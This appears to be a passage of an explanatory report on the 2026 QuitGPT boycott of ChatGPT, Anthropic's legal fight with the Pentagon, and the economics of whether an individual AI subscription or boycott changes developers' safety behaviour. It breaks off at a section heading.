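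Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was at first a separate matter. The company had a $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises a later court filing in which Anthropic said it had agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic was therefore willing to do most military work, and anyone who switched to Claude to avoid funding a military supplier had misunderstood the dispute.

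Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the Pentagon's final terms in late February. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). Hours later Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would put its models on the classified network. Many reports valued this deal at up to $200 million, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) traces that figure to a contract OpenAI had won the previous June.

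Over the weekend, people posted guides to deleting a ChatGPT account and moving to Claude. Some accused Altman of opportunism because he had publicly supported Anthropic's position before taking the contract. QuitGPT added the contract to its complaints and organised a protest outside OpenAI's headquarters.

### Two courts, two answers

The government acted against Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each action in a separate court. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that on 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under the narrower law, which covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The judge found that enforcing a contract's limits in good faith was neither sabotage nor subversion, and that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

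On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation covers any person who might "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that Anthropic did this by training Claude to decline certain tasks, and that its motives did not matter. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that the government could now treat any contractor as a risk if it enforces lawful restrictions that officials dislike. Defence contractors still cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

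Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

Anthropic says the blacklisting has lost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year, so replacing each billion would take more than four million new subscribers who stayed for a year. Anthropic has a reason to give the court a high figure, and the court's majority was sceptical of its claim of reputational harm because investors reportedly valued the company at over $900 billion.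 But if the loss was anywhere near that large, sympathetic individuals would have struggled to make up for it by subscribing.

### What the app figures measure

The most widely quoted figure is that Americans' uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in one day. This is an estimate by Sensor Tower, an app analytics company, reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). For every 100 people who removed the app on Friday 27 February, 395 removed it on Saturday. Sensor Tower did not publish Friday's total, so Saturday's could be 3,950 or 395,000. Deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription or stop someone using ChatGPT in a web browser.

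According to Lee, one-star reviews rose 775% on Saturday, 100% on Sunday and 480% on Monday, when there were just over 5,000. These figures imply that there were about 860 on Sunday, 430 on Saturday and only 50 or so on Friday. Because the starting number was so small, a few thousand people were enough to produce a hundredfold increase in three days.

She compares the jump in uninstalls with an average daily change of 9% over the previous 30 days. That average must reflect large swings up and down, because steady growth of 9% a day would have multiplied uninstalls by 13 in a month. A figure that rises by 50% one day and falls by a third the next has an average daily change of about 8% but no overall growth. A better comparison is between average daily uninstalls, which were about three times as high from 28 February to 3 March as in the previous 30 days.

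The table shows Lee's other daily changes for the United States.

| Measure | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | Not given |
| ChatGPT daily users | Not given | −13% | −5% |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

ChatGPT's downloads rose 14% on Friday, then fell 13% and 5% over the next two days, which left them only about 6% below Thursday's level. Claude's downloads doubled in two days, rising 37% and then 51%. Part of the fall in ChatGPT's daily users may be because fewer people work at the weekend. Lee reports that the app's daily users were down 2% from the previous week and visits to the website were down 17%. She dates the earlier figures to Monday 23 February, so both falls may partly reflect the difference between a Monday and a Sunday.

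Claude reached first place in Apple's American app store that weekend. The ranking reflects new downloads, so an app that most interested people already have is at a disadvantage. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. If Claude had doubled its audience by taking users only from ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost about 1.7% of its users. By mid-March ChatGPT was back in first place, and 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store* (2026) called the backlash "short-lived".

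Some effect lasted a little longer. Uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April, according to The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing*. But ChatGPT also had far more users by then, with monthly users up 78% in the year to April. If both figures cover the same users, the uninstall rate per user in April was 2.32 ÷ 1.78 = 1.3 times the rate a year earlier. In March it was probably two to three times the earlier rate, so most of the increase had disappeared within about a month.

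### How many people took part?

Nobody outside the campaign has verified how many people joined the boycott. SRF's *Boykott gegen ChatGPT* reports that the organisers claimed 700,000 supporters in February, when only about 17,000 people had registered on the website. By 3 March they claimed 1.5 million, which, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026), included people who had shared a boycott message without necessarily cancelling anything. The organisers soon raised the claim to 2.5 million. If the proportion who registered had stayed the same as in February, that would mean about 61,000 registrations.

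Even the campaign's own figure of 2.5 million people would be small for OpenAI, which had about 900 million weekly users at the time. If all 2.5 million had used ChatGPT every week and all had left, OpenAI would have lost 0.28% of its users. If all of them had also been paying $20 a month, it would have lost $50 million a month. That is $600 million a year, or 2% of the roughly $30 billion in revenue it was aiming for in 2026.

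*How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) estimates the loss using a more realistic mix of free and paying users. If ten million people left, four times as many as the campaign claimed, and 5% of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscriptions and $10 million a month, or 0.4% of its target revenue.

### What else moved users from ChatGPT to Claude

Supporters of the boycott often cited a fall in ChatGPT's share of the American chatbot app market from 69.1% to 45.3%. *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the research firm Apptopia measured this fall between January 2025 and January 2026. That period ended before OpenAI signed the contract, when QuitGPT had barely started.

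The same data suggest that ethics had little to do with ChatGPT's loss of share. ChatGPT lost 23.8 percentage points, while Gemini gained 10.5 and Grok gained 13.6. These two gains account for the whole loss, and Grok's developer, xAI, has one of the worst records in the safety ratings. ChatGPT was still growing, with 168% more monthly users in January 2026 than a year before, but its share fell because its rivals were growing even faster.

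Claude's rise also had more than one cause. Anthropic had just run Super Bowl adverts mocking OpenAI's decision to put adverts in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Claude ranked 42nd in the app store before Anthropic's adverts ran and had stayed in the top ten since. But Lee's data put Claude more than 20 places below the top on 22 February. If Lee is right, much of the adverts' effect had faded by then, and the Pentagon dispute explains more of the rise. Either way, adverts from early February can't easily explain why downloads doubled on the last two days of the month.

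Anthropic had also recently added a feature to Claude that lets people import what another chatbot has stored about them, which made switching easier. Some people were leaving ChatGPT because of its adverts or because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o. The web-traffic firm Similarweb estimated that Claude's weekly downloads were about 20 times their January level, but said the defence dispute might not be the only reason.

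The order of events shows that many people were rewarding Anthropic as well as punishing OpenAI. Claude's downloads jumped by 37% on the Friday, and OpenAI's deal only became public late that day. Marketing researchers use the term "buycott" for buying from a company to support its conduct. It can help a developer that has taken a costly stand even if its rival loses very little.

ChatGPT kept growing after the boycott, which limits how much the boycott can have hurt it. It had 1.2 billion weekly users by November, 300 million more than in late February. That is an average gain of more than a million a day, enough to replace all 2.5 million claimed boycotters in under three days. Paying subscribers roughly doubled, from 50 million to almost 100 million, though the $8 plan must have helped. ChatGPT might have grown slightly faster without the boycott, but a loss of that size would be impossible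 to see in the totals. Claude was still a minority choice in Zou's June survey.

### What OpenAI changed in the contract

OpenAI announced new contract terms on 2 March, three days after Altman announced the deal. It published extracts from both versions in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

| Subject | Original terms | Terms after 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
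| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | Included in the ban on deliberate surveillance |
| Military intelligence agencies, such as the NSA | Not excluded | Excluded unless they sign a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | AI may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | No change announced |

The reference to bought data is the most useful addition. American companies sell records of people's movements and web browsing, and the Pentagon has bought them for years. The original clause covered only "private information", and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says that wording would have left those records available for analysis.

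Several lawyers and former officials doubt that the new wording prevents much. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) points to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", because American intelligence agencies have long collected Americans' messages while spying on foreigners, and they call this incidental and legal. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, argued that the Pentagon might not even count compiling a dossier on a citizen as surveillance. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, was also critical. He said that only publishing the contract could settle the matter, and OpenAI had refused to publish it. The exclusion of the NSA does not appear in the clauses OpenAI quoted, so outsiders can't tell whether it is binding.

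When Axios reported the changes, the two sides had agreed on the new language but had not formally signed it. If the language did enter the contract, it modestly improves the terms on surveillance but doesn't address autonomous weapons, the other half of Anthropic's objection.

### Who made OpenAI change it?

Altman asked the Pentagon to rework the contract, according to Axios, after widespread criticism that it still allowed mass surveillance. He conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". It's hard to tell whose criticism persuaded him.

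OpenAI can see its cancellations every day, so it would have known that customers left over the weekend. But three days was too short for the losses to matter financially, and OpenAI couldn't have learned from the phrase "Cancel ChatGPT" which clause to rewrite. The additions to the terms match a specific objection, that the original version didn't cover data bought from companies. Legal critics were more likely to raise that than departing subscribers were.

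Employees had more direct influence over OpenAI than subscribers did. Townhall (2026) reports that almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees had signed a protest. Altman apologized to employees first, in an internal post he later shared publicly, and called a staff meeting for the next day. OpenAI can replace a subscriber more easily than an experienced researcher, and Anthropic was an obvious place for an unhappy researcher to go.

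Political pressure is a weaker explanation for the new terms. Senator Ron Wyden confirmed to The Intercept that the Pentagon had bought Americans' data, but his comments appeared after OpenAI announced the terms. The Pentagon had some reason to agree to them, because it was also trying to reassure the public that it didn't intend to spy on Americans.

Criticism from staff and experts, made more urgent by the loss of customers, is probably the best explanation for the new clauses. The organisers' original demand, that OpenAI's leaders stop their political donations, has apparently not been met. They had promised to continue until it was, and the campaign was still urging people to delete ChatGPT in June, according to *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026).

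### How other boycotts have worked

The best-measured comparison is the 2020 boycott of Goya, an American food company whose chief executive had praised Trump. On social media, calls for a boycott outnumbered calls to support the company. But Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found from household purchase records that Goya's sales rose by about 22%, mainly because Trump's supporters bought more. The increase disappeared within three weeks. The researchers found no matching fall in sales in strongly Democratic areas, and no detectable boycott by Goya's core Latino customers.

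The Goya result is a good reason to distrust online support for a boycott as a measure of lost sales. As in the ChatGPT episode, the surge faded quickly. But Goya's extra sales went to the company being boycotted, whereas the dispute over ChatGPT helped a competitor. Some people who came to Claude because of the news will have stayed because they liked the product, so a buycott of a new service has a better chance of lasting than a one-off purchase of beans.

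Brayden King, a sociologist who studied American boycotts from 1990 to 2005, found that companies were more likely to give in when a boycott attracted a lot of media coverage. He argues that boycotts work more by damaging a company's reputation than by reducing its number of customers. Reputational damage fits OpenAI's behaviour better than lost revenue does, since the company changed the contract within days and Altman's apology was about how the deal looked. The unverified number of participants may therefore have mattered even if it was wrong, because it gave journalists something to report.

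Another sociologist, Dana Fisher, thinks a boycott rarely changes a company's behaviour unless a critical mass of customers takes part, according to SRF. Alberto tries to estimate that mass from an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues (2018), in which groups of 20 people had settled on a shared convention. A committed minority could overturn the convention once it made up about 25% of the group. A quarter of ChatGPT's users would have been 225 million people. However, Alberto admits that customers don't have to agree on one chatbot as the groups had to agree on one convention, and that a company can give in long before a quarter of its customers leave.

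### Are narrow, easy boycotts more effective?

Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian and one of QuitGPT's first prominent supporters, argued in *The Guardian* that the campaign had great potential because it was "narrow and easy". It had one clear target, and people had plenty of good alternatives. He gave the boycotts of Nestlé in 1977 and Bud Light in 2023 as precedents.

Bregman is right that a boycott attracts more people when it is easy to join, and most chatbot users in Awan and colleagues' survey already had a second product to switch to. TechRadar points out that leaving is harder for people who have built their work around ChatGPT. But users who can switch easily can also come back easily, and ChatGPT's quick return to the top of the app store suggests that many people's interest in leaving was brief.

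QuitGPT targeted one company, but its complaints grew to include donations, immigration enforcement and military work. Most of the people who deleted the app in late February were probably reacting to the contract, so OpenAI could respond to them by amending a clause of it without doing anything about the donations. A campaign with one demand would have made it harder for the company to choose which complaint to address.

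Bregman's precedents support him only in part. Bud Light's sales fell by about a quarter after conservatives objected to a promotion with a transgender influencer, and stayed low, so an easy boycott can do lasting damage. But drinkers often buy beer in front of friends, who may disapprove of the brand, while hardly anyone sees which chatbot a person uses. The Nestlé campaign focused on one issue, the marketing of baby formula in poor countries, but took seven years to win an agreement from the company. Bregman has also compared QuitGPT to the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955, which was narrow but extremely hard. Black residents walked or shared cars for more than a year, and bus segregation ended after a court ruling.

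Looking only at successful boycotts can't show that they succeeded because they were narrow and easy. The Goya boycott also had a single target, and shoppers could pick another brand from the same shelf, but it failed.

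## Does one subscription make a difference?

One subscription will almost certainly not change what an AI developer does. Its expected effect, the chance of making a difference multiplied by the size of that difference, is very small but probably not zero. A $20 monthly subscription comes to $240 a year, about three billionths of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which was $81 billion at the end of October 2026 according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Since early 2023, when OpenAI began charging for ChatGPT, people who worry about AI have argued over whether such payments matter.

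### The forum debates of 2023 and 2024

Much of the argument took place on two websites, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Members of the Forum try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and many members of LessWrong think advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Many of these people considered OpenAI reckless but found GPT-4 very useful, and using it through ChatGPT cost $20 a month.

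Some members proposed a boycott, because subscribers were paying a company to build what they feared. They added that campaigners are more convincing when they give something up, as vegans do. Opponents replied that $20 was negligible, that personal boycotts might distract people from research and lobbying, and that people working on AI safety needed to understand the best models. One member who planned to spend $480 on ChatGPT over two years decided to donate the same amount, split between MIRI and GovAI, two organisations that work on risks from AI.

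The debate returned in May 2024, when OpenAI disbanded the team that studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Some subscribers had reasoned that paying OpenAI was probably fine because well-informed safety researchers were willing to work there. When several of those researchers resigned, the same reasoning became an argument against paying, and some subscribers cancelled or moved to Claude. Others kept paying because ChatGPT made them more productive. One commenter argued that the $20 itself mattered less than the evidence it gave investors that people would pay for AI.

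### How a payment reaches a research budget

The commenter was right about how AI companies paid for their growth at the time. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure but had revenue of about $4.6 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Investors covered the difference. Customers now cover more of the costs. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026.

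A subscription can therefore add to a developer's research budget in two ways. The company can spend whatever is left of the $240 after paying for the computing the subscriber uses. It can also raise more from investors, because higher revenue tends to raise its valuation, so each new share sells for more.

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 gives a rough idea of the second effect. Investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, or $18.50 for each dollar of annualised revenue. Including a private sale of shares, it raised $107.3 billion, about 7% of that valuation. At those rates, $240 of revenue adds about $4,440 to the valuation and brings in roughly $318 from investors, more than the subscriber paid.

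These are averages, and one more subscriber may add much less. Valuations also change for reasons unrelated to sales. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October and at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell in November. Yet Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October.

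Extra money may also go unspent for a while. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion. But he puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Its savings and the proceeds of the listing cover less than a third of that, so future sales will have to pay for much of the rest. Losing one subscriber won't change this year's research plans, but revenue limits what the company can afford over several years.

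### What would it cost to offset a subscription?

In 2025 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum built a model of how much a subscriber would have to donate to AI safety charities to cancel the harm of paying an AI company. It assumes that the payment is harmful because it brings a dangerous superintelligence slightly closer. The calculation is

donation = P × V × R × C ÷ S,

where P is the price of the subscription, V the valuation that each dollar of revenue adds, R the share of that valuation the company raises and spends, S the industry's yearly spending and C the cost of offsetting all the harm the industry does.

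For V the model uses 7, a typical figure for start-ups in 2025. Anthropic's valuation was then 36 times its revenue, but the model's author put the difference down to investors' hopes for future products. R is between 5% and 20%. S is $66 billion, an estimate based on what OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had raised, assuming that the money would last 18 months and that the three made up half the industry. (By that method the amounts listed in the post come to $84 billion, which would lower the answer by about a fifth.)

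C is the hardest to estimate. The author guessed that AI safety groups spend $30 million to $100 million a year, and that 10 to 100 times as much would be enough to cancel the harm. That gives a range of $300 million to $10 billion.

| Step, for a $240 subscription | Low inputs | High inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Added valuation (× 7) | $1,680 | $1,680 |
| Extra money raised and spent (5% or 20%) | $84 | $336 |
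| Share of $66 billion in industry spending | 1.3 billionths | 5.1 billionths |
| Cost of offsetting all harm | $300 million | $10 billion |
| Donation needed | $0.38 | $51 |

The model's median estimate is $0.06 per dollar of subscription, or $14.40 a year. Its mean is $0.87 per dollar, or about $209 a year, which is far above even the high column. The mean can be that high because the model's ranges cover only the likely values, and inputs can fall outside them. Occasionally several inputs are very high at once, and multiplying them gives an enormous donation.

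Suppose a model had ten equally likely results, nine of them $0.06 and one $8.16. The median would be $0.06, but the mean would be (9 × $0.06 + $8.16) ÷ 10 = $0.87. A subscriber who donated at the median rate would probably give enough, but would fall far short in the worst cases. Donating at the mean rate would cover the harm on average. However, the mean is less reliable than the median because it depends mostly on extreme cases that nobody has good evidence about.

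### The same model with 2026 figures

AI companies are spending far more than the amount assumed in the model. Based on the first-half figures, Anthropic's costs were $14.7 billion ($16.3 billion − $1.6 billion). In the third quarter it had revenue of $16.96 billion and, according to Mowshowitz, an adjusted operating margin of 11%, so its costs were about $15.1 billion. If it spends the same amount in the fourth quarter, its 2026 costs will total around $45 billion, two-thirds of the amount assumed in the model for the whole industry.

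Most of the $80.7 billion net loss in the headline of Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) came from a rise in the value of notes that investors could convert into shares. The company did not spend that money, so the net loss would be the wrong figure to use here.

The industry is spending $180 billion if Anthropic accounts for a quarter of the total, or $450 billion if it accounts for a tenth, which is roughly the share the original model implied. The table also shows results using Anthropic's actual ratio of valuation to revenue, 18.5, instead of 7.

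| Industry spending | Valuation per dollar of revenue | Median donation for $240 | Mean donation for $240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $66 billion (original) | 7 | $14.40 | $209 |
| $180 billion | 7 | $5.28 | $77 |
| $450 billion | 7 | $2.11 | $31 |
| $180 billion | 18.5 | $13.95 | $202 |
| $450 billion | 18.5 | $5.58 | $81 |

If the cost of offsetting all the harm stays the same, higher industry spending lowers the donation because each subscription becomes a smaller share of the total spending. But an industry that spends several times as much probably does more harm. If the cost of offsetting that harm rises in proportion to spending, the donation goes back to $209.

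Only the price of the subscription is known exactly. Company accounts give reasonable estimates of spending, valuations and money raised, but not of how much one more dollar of revenue changes them. The cost of offsetting all harm is a guess, and if it is ten times too low, so is the donation. The model also relies on the assumption that enough spending would make AI safe, which the author admits is false. The result shows that a moderate donation could plausibly outweigh a subscription, but a subscriber shouldn't treat $0.87 as a measured price. The author rounded it to $1 and decided to donate that much for every dollar spent on Claude.

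### The objection that one buyer changes nothing

The model spreads the industry's harm evenly over every dollar. A sceptic can reply that the developer would train the same AI models with or without any one subscriber, and that one subscriber's share of the harm is therefore zero. Philosophers call this the inefficacy objection and have mostly discussed it using examples about buying chicken.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on his orders. But a shopper who doesn't know how many others will buy has a 1 in 25 chance of being in a group of exactly 25, 50 or 75 buyers, where one purchase fewer would have meant one crate fewer. The expected effect is therefore (1 ÷ 25) × 25 = 1 chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered each chicken separately. In general, if n purchases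 together cause harm B and benefit g, the expected value of each one is

g/n − B/n,

which is negative whenever the total harm exceeds the total benefit.

Kagan makes an exception for a shopper who somehow knows that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day. He accepts that this shopper's purchase does no harm, because a 67th purchase can't trigger an order.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that real buyers are often close to that exception. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, buying a shirt should cause about one more shirt to exist. But the buyer knows that sales have never been near 18,001, so the chance of triggering the larger print run is far below 1 in 5,000.

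Suppose Richard's sales follow a bell curve with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500. The chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt is then about 1 in 80 billion. Multiplying that chance by the 5,000 extra shirts gives an expected effect of 0.00000006 of a shirt. Budolfson thinks that waste and spare stock in real supply chains protect production from small changes in demand in much the same way.

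Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that spare stock only moves the thresholds further apart, so a purchase is less likely to reach one but has a larger effect if it does. Richard's customers can ignore the threshold because they know exactly where it is and how many shirts he usually sells, but shoppers rarely know either. Hedden also argues that purchases may matter most through their effect on investment, since lower profits discourage new producers and leave existing ones with less to spend. He concedes that no argument can settle this without facts about the particular market. *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* calls attempts to show that individual vegans make a difference "unsuccessful or at best inconclusive".

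Here is the same dispute with subscriptions, using invented numbers. Suppose a developer adds $120 million to its research budget for every 500,000 subscribers.

- If the final number of subscribers could be anything within a range of 10 million, that range contains 20 thresholds. The chance of tipping one is 20 ÷ 10 million, or 1 in 500,000, and the expected effect is $120 million ÷ 500,000 = $240.
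- If the buyer knows that the final number will be between 100,000 and 400,000 above the last threshold, the expected effect is zero.

AI is probably closer to the first case. ChatGPT's paying subscribers roughly doubled between February and November 2026, and hardly anyone could have predicted the total to within half a million. Subscribers also pay the developer directly, so the supply chain is shorter than a chicken farm's. Hedden's point about investment applies especially well to AI, since investors in AI companies watch revenue growth closely. As Budolfson would expect, Anthropic's large savings protect its plans from small losses of revenue, but mainly in the short run. A $240 subscription therefore probably raises the developer's expected spending by between a few dollars and a few hundred dollars.

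### Paying the best-rated developer

People who agree about the dangers of AI disagree about whether that extra spending does good or harm. They usually argue about Anthropic, which has the best overall grade in the AI Safety Index.

The best argument for paying Anthropic is its own bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful developers should be at the frontier. Customers' money then helps determine who employs the leading researchers and whom governments listen to. When Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that having stronger finances "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. But a company that had stopped being careful would probably make the same promise.

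The best case against subscribing comes largely from Anthropic's own prospectus. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, the prospectus also warns that using AI to speed up research may make the company's models advance faster than its safety work. On this view, a subscription funds the faster AI development that worries the subscriber, and it also puts pressure on rivals. The Paypers reports that OpenAI hurried to secure money from investors before Anthropic's listing and told them it might cut prices further.

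Both sides could accept that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and still disagree about paying it. Suppose that, after counting how rivals respond, $240 paid to a less careful developer does 10 units of harm and $240 paid to a careful one does 6. A customer who switches from the first to the second prevents 4 units of harm, but someone who had no subscription before and subscribes to the careful one causes 6. That purchase does good only if the careful company's extra revenue makes the world safer than if nobody had spent the money, and the two sides disagree about whether it does.

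This makes switching to a more careful company easier to defend than starting a new subscription. For someone who already uses ChatGPT, replacing it with Claude is easier to defend than adding Claude. The offset model comes from someone who paid for Claude but thought, without being confident, that speeding up even Anthropic was probably bad. Much of the disagreement is about how rivals respond, so models of how companies race against each other can help.

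### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied customers can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit costs the company money, but a developer that loses a subscriber can't tell whether the reason was a military contract, a price rise or a better model elsewhere. Customers who complain can name the problem, but the company can ignore them if they will keep paying anyway.

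Complaints therefore carry more weight when the company believes the customer might leave. A subscriber's influence is limited, and most of it comes from cancelling and saying why, or from saying in advance what would lead them to cancel. OpenAI's revised military contract is an example of what detailed criticism can achieve when customers are also leaving.

Hirschman observed that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, although they would also have complained most effectively. If everybody who worries about safety leaves OpenAI, its remaining customers will be those who care least about it. He also warned that when all the companies in a market share a fault, unhappy customers may just swap one company for another. ChatGPT users annoyed about military work might move to Gemini while annoyed Gemini users move to ChatGPT, and neither company would lose customers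 overall.

How much a customer can influence a developer by speaking up also depends heavily on the customer's size. A firm with a large account can write a condition about safety tests into its contract. An individual can't, but can complain in public, where journalists and the developer's own employees may notice.

### Free use, abstention, donations and politics

Using a free version keeps the subscriber's $20 from the company, which may still earn money from adverts. During the 2024 debate, one member argued that people should avoid the free version too, because their conversations might be worth more to OpenAI as training data than the subscription. Someone who wants to use a chatbot without supporting its developer should at least turn off training on their conversations, and should prefer a chatbot without adverts.

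Giving up AI altogether avoids these problems and makes a person who campaigns against it somewhat more credible. Somebody who rarely uses a chatbot loses almost nothing by quitting, but a safety researcher may get less done and understand the risks less well.

One clear advantage of donating is that AI safety is a much smaller field than AI. If safety groups spend $30 million to $100 million a year, as in the offset model, $240 is between 2.4 and 8 millionths of their budget. That share is about 800 to 2,700 times as large as $240's share of Anthropic's revenue. The donation doesn't necessarily do 800 times as much good. One commenter in 2024 thought that safety projects were short of skilled people rather than money, and that large donors had already funded the best ones. But GovAI said in 2023 that it was short of money for hiring and for expanding its programmes.

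Critics also object to offsetting on principle. Some compare it to eating factory-farmed meat and then donating to an animal charity, and think people should avoid doing the harm instead of offsetting it. Others see no reason to match the donation to the subscription. They argue that a person with $240 to give away should donate it wherever it will do the most good, even if that has nothing to do with AI. Supporters answer that a public promise to match one's spending may persuade others to do the same.

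Political action can affect every developer, including those a buyer would never pay. It is also better suited to external risk, because a law can make companies take precautions that their customers have no private reason to pay for. One vote or letter is as unlikely to be decisive as one subscription, so Kagan's reasoning and Budolfson's doubts also apply here. But investors take the possibility of regulation seriously. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* includes a possible crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress among their worries about the listing. In 2023, some forum members worried instead that a mass movement might push for badly designed rules, since even specialists weren't sure which ones to ask for.

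Most of these options can be combined. Writing to a legislator takes an hour and costs nothing, whichever chatbot the writer uses. Somebody who needs AI for work can pay the developer they distrust least, tell it what would make them leave, and donate as well. A person with little time or money would probably do more good by donating or writing a letter than by spending an evening choosing between two $20 subscriptions.

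## When does competition reward safety?

Competition rewards safety when safety protects buyers and they can recognise it, or when the law makes careless companies pay for harming others. It tends to punish safety when strangers bear most of the risk and a cautious company would lose its lead. Several economists and mathematicians have modelled that second situation, and in some of their models companies that care only about profit still choose to slow down.

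### One sale and a $3 safety measure

Suppose a safety measure adds $3 a year to the cost of serving one user. It saves the user $2 in expected losses, perhaps by stopping an agent from deleting files, and saves other people $5. The total benefit is $7, so the measure is worth having. But a self-interested user will pay at most $2 extra for it, so a developer that adds it loses at least $1 a year on each such user.

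If the measure saved the user $4 instead, the user would pay the $3 it costs, and strangers would get their $5 of protection free. Markets therefore supply product safety better than protection from risks to other people.

A less selfish buyer who values a stranger's dollar at 20 cents would pay $2 + (0.2 × $5) = $3, which just covers the cost. But there is little evidence that many customers pay extra to protect others, and a few such customers aren't enough. If 10 of a developer's 100 users would pay $3 more and the other 90 would pay only $2 more, raising everyone's price by $3 would drive the 90 to a careless rival. The developer could sell a careful version to the 10, but that would prevent only $50 of the $500 of harm to strangers.

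### Reputation, liability and regulation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) examine what else could make safety profitable. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, and Askell later co-wrote Claude's constitution for Anthropic.

Reputation gives a company a reason to protect its customers if it expects to deal with them for years, but only if customers find out which products are unsafe. Safety is largely a credence good, meaning that customers can't easily judge it even after using the product. They may not learn that a product is unsafe until it causes an accident, which is too late if the first accident is a catastrophe. The developer may also overestimate its model's safety, and then it will spend too little on safety even if customers would pay for more.

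Liability makes a company compensate the people it harms. In the example above, the measure would pay for itself if the developer had to pay for just $1 of the $5 in harm to strangers. But Askell and colleagues point out that a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose the developer has 100 million users and the $5 per user comes from a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that costs strangers $5 trillion. A company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its listing, could lose all of that in court, an expected cost of $1.50 per user. Added to the $2 that the user would pay, this justifies the measure. A company worth $500 billion would face an expected cost of only 50 cents per user and would rationally skip the measure.

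Courts also struggle with harm that has many causes, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, and future generations can't sue anyone today.

Regulation can require all developers to take a safety measure, so a careful developer no longer loses customers to a careless one. Askell and colleagues think this is how the drug industry avoids a race to the bottom on safety, with help from liability and buyers' demands. AI is harder to regulate because officials need to understand a complicated technology that changes quickly, and companies can move to another country. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions were starting to require some practices by law.

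An industry can also regulate itself. American nuclear power companies run a body that inspects their plants, and it has a better reputation than a similar scheme in the chemicals industry. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because the nuclear body works with a government regulator that can impose real penalties.

Very fast progress would weaken reputation and liability as incentives for safety, because a developer that suddenly pulled years ahead could gain a huge advantage before customers or courts had time to respond.

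### When carelessness pays

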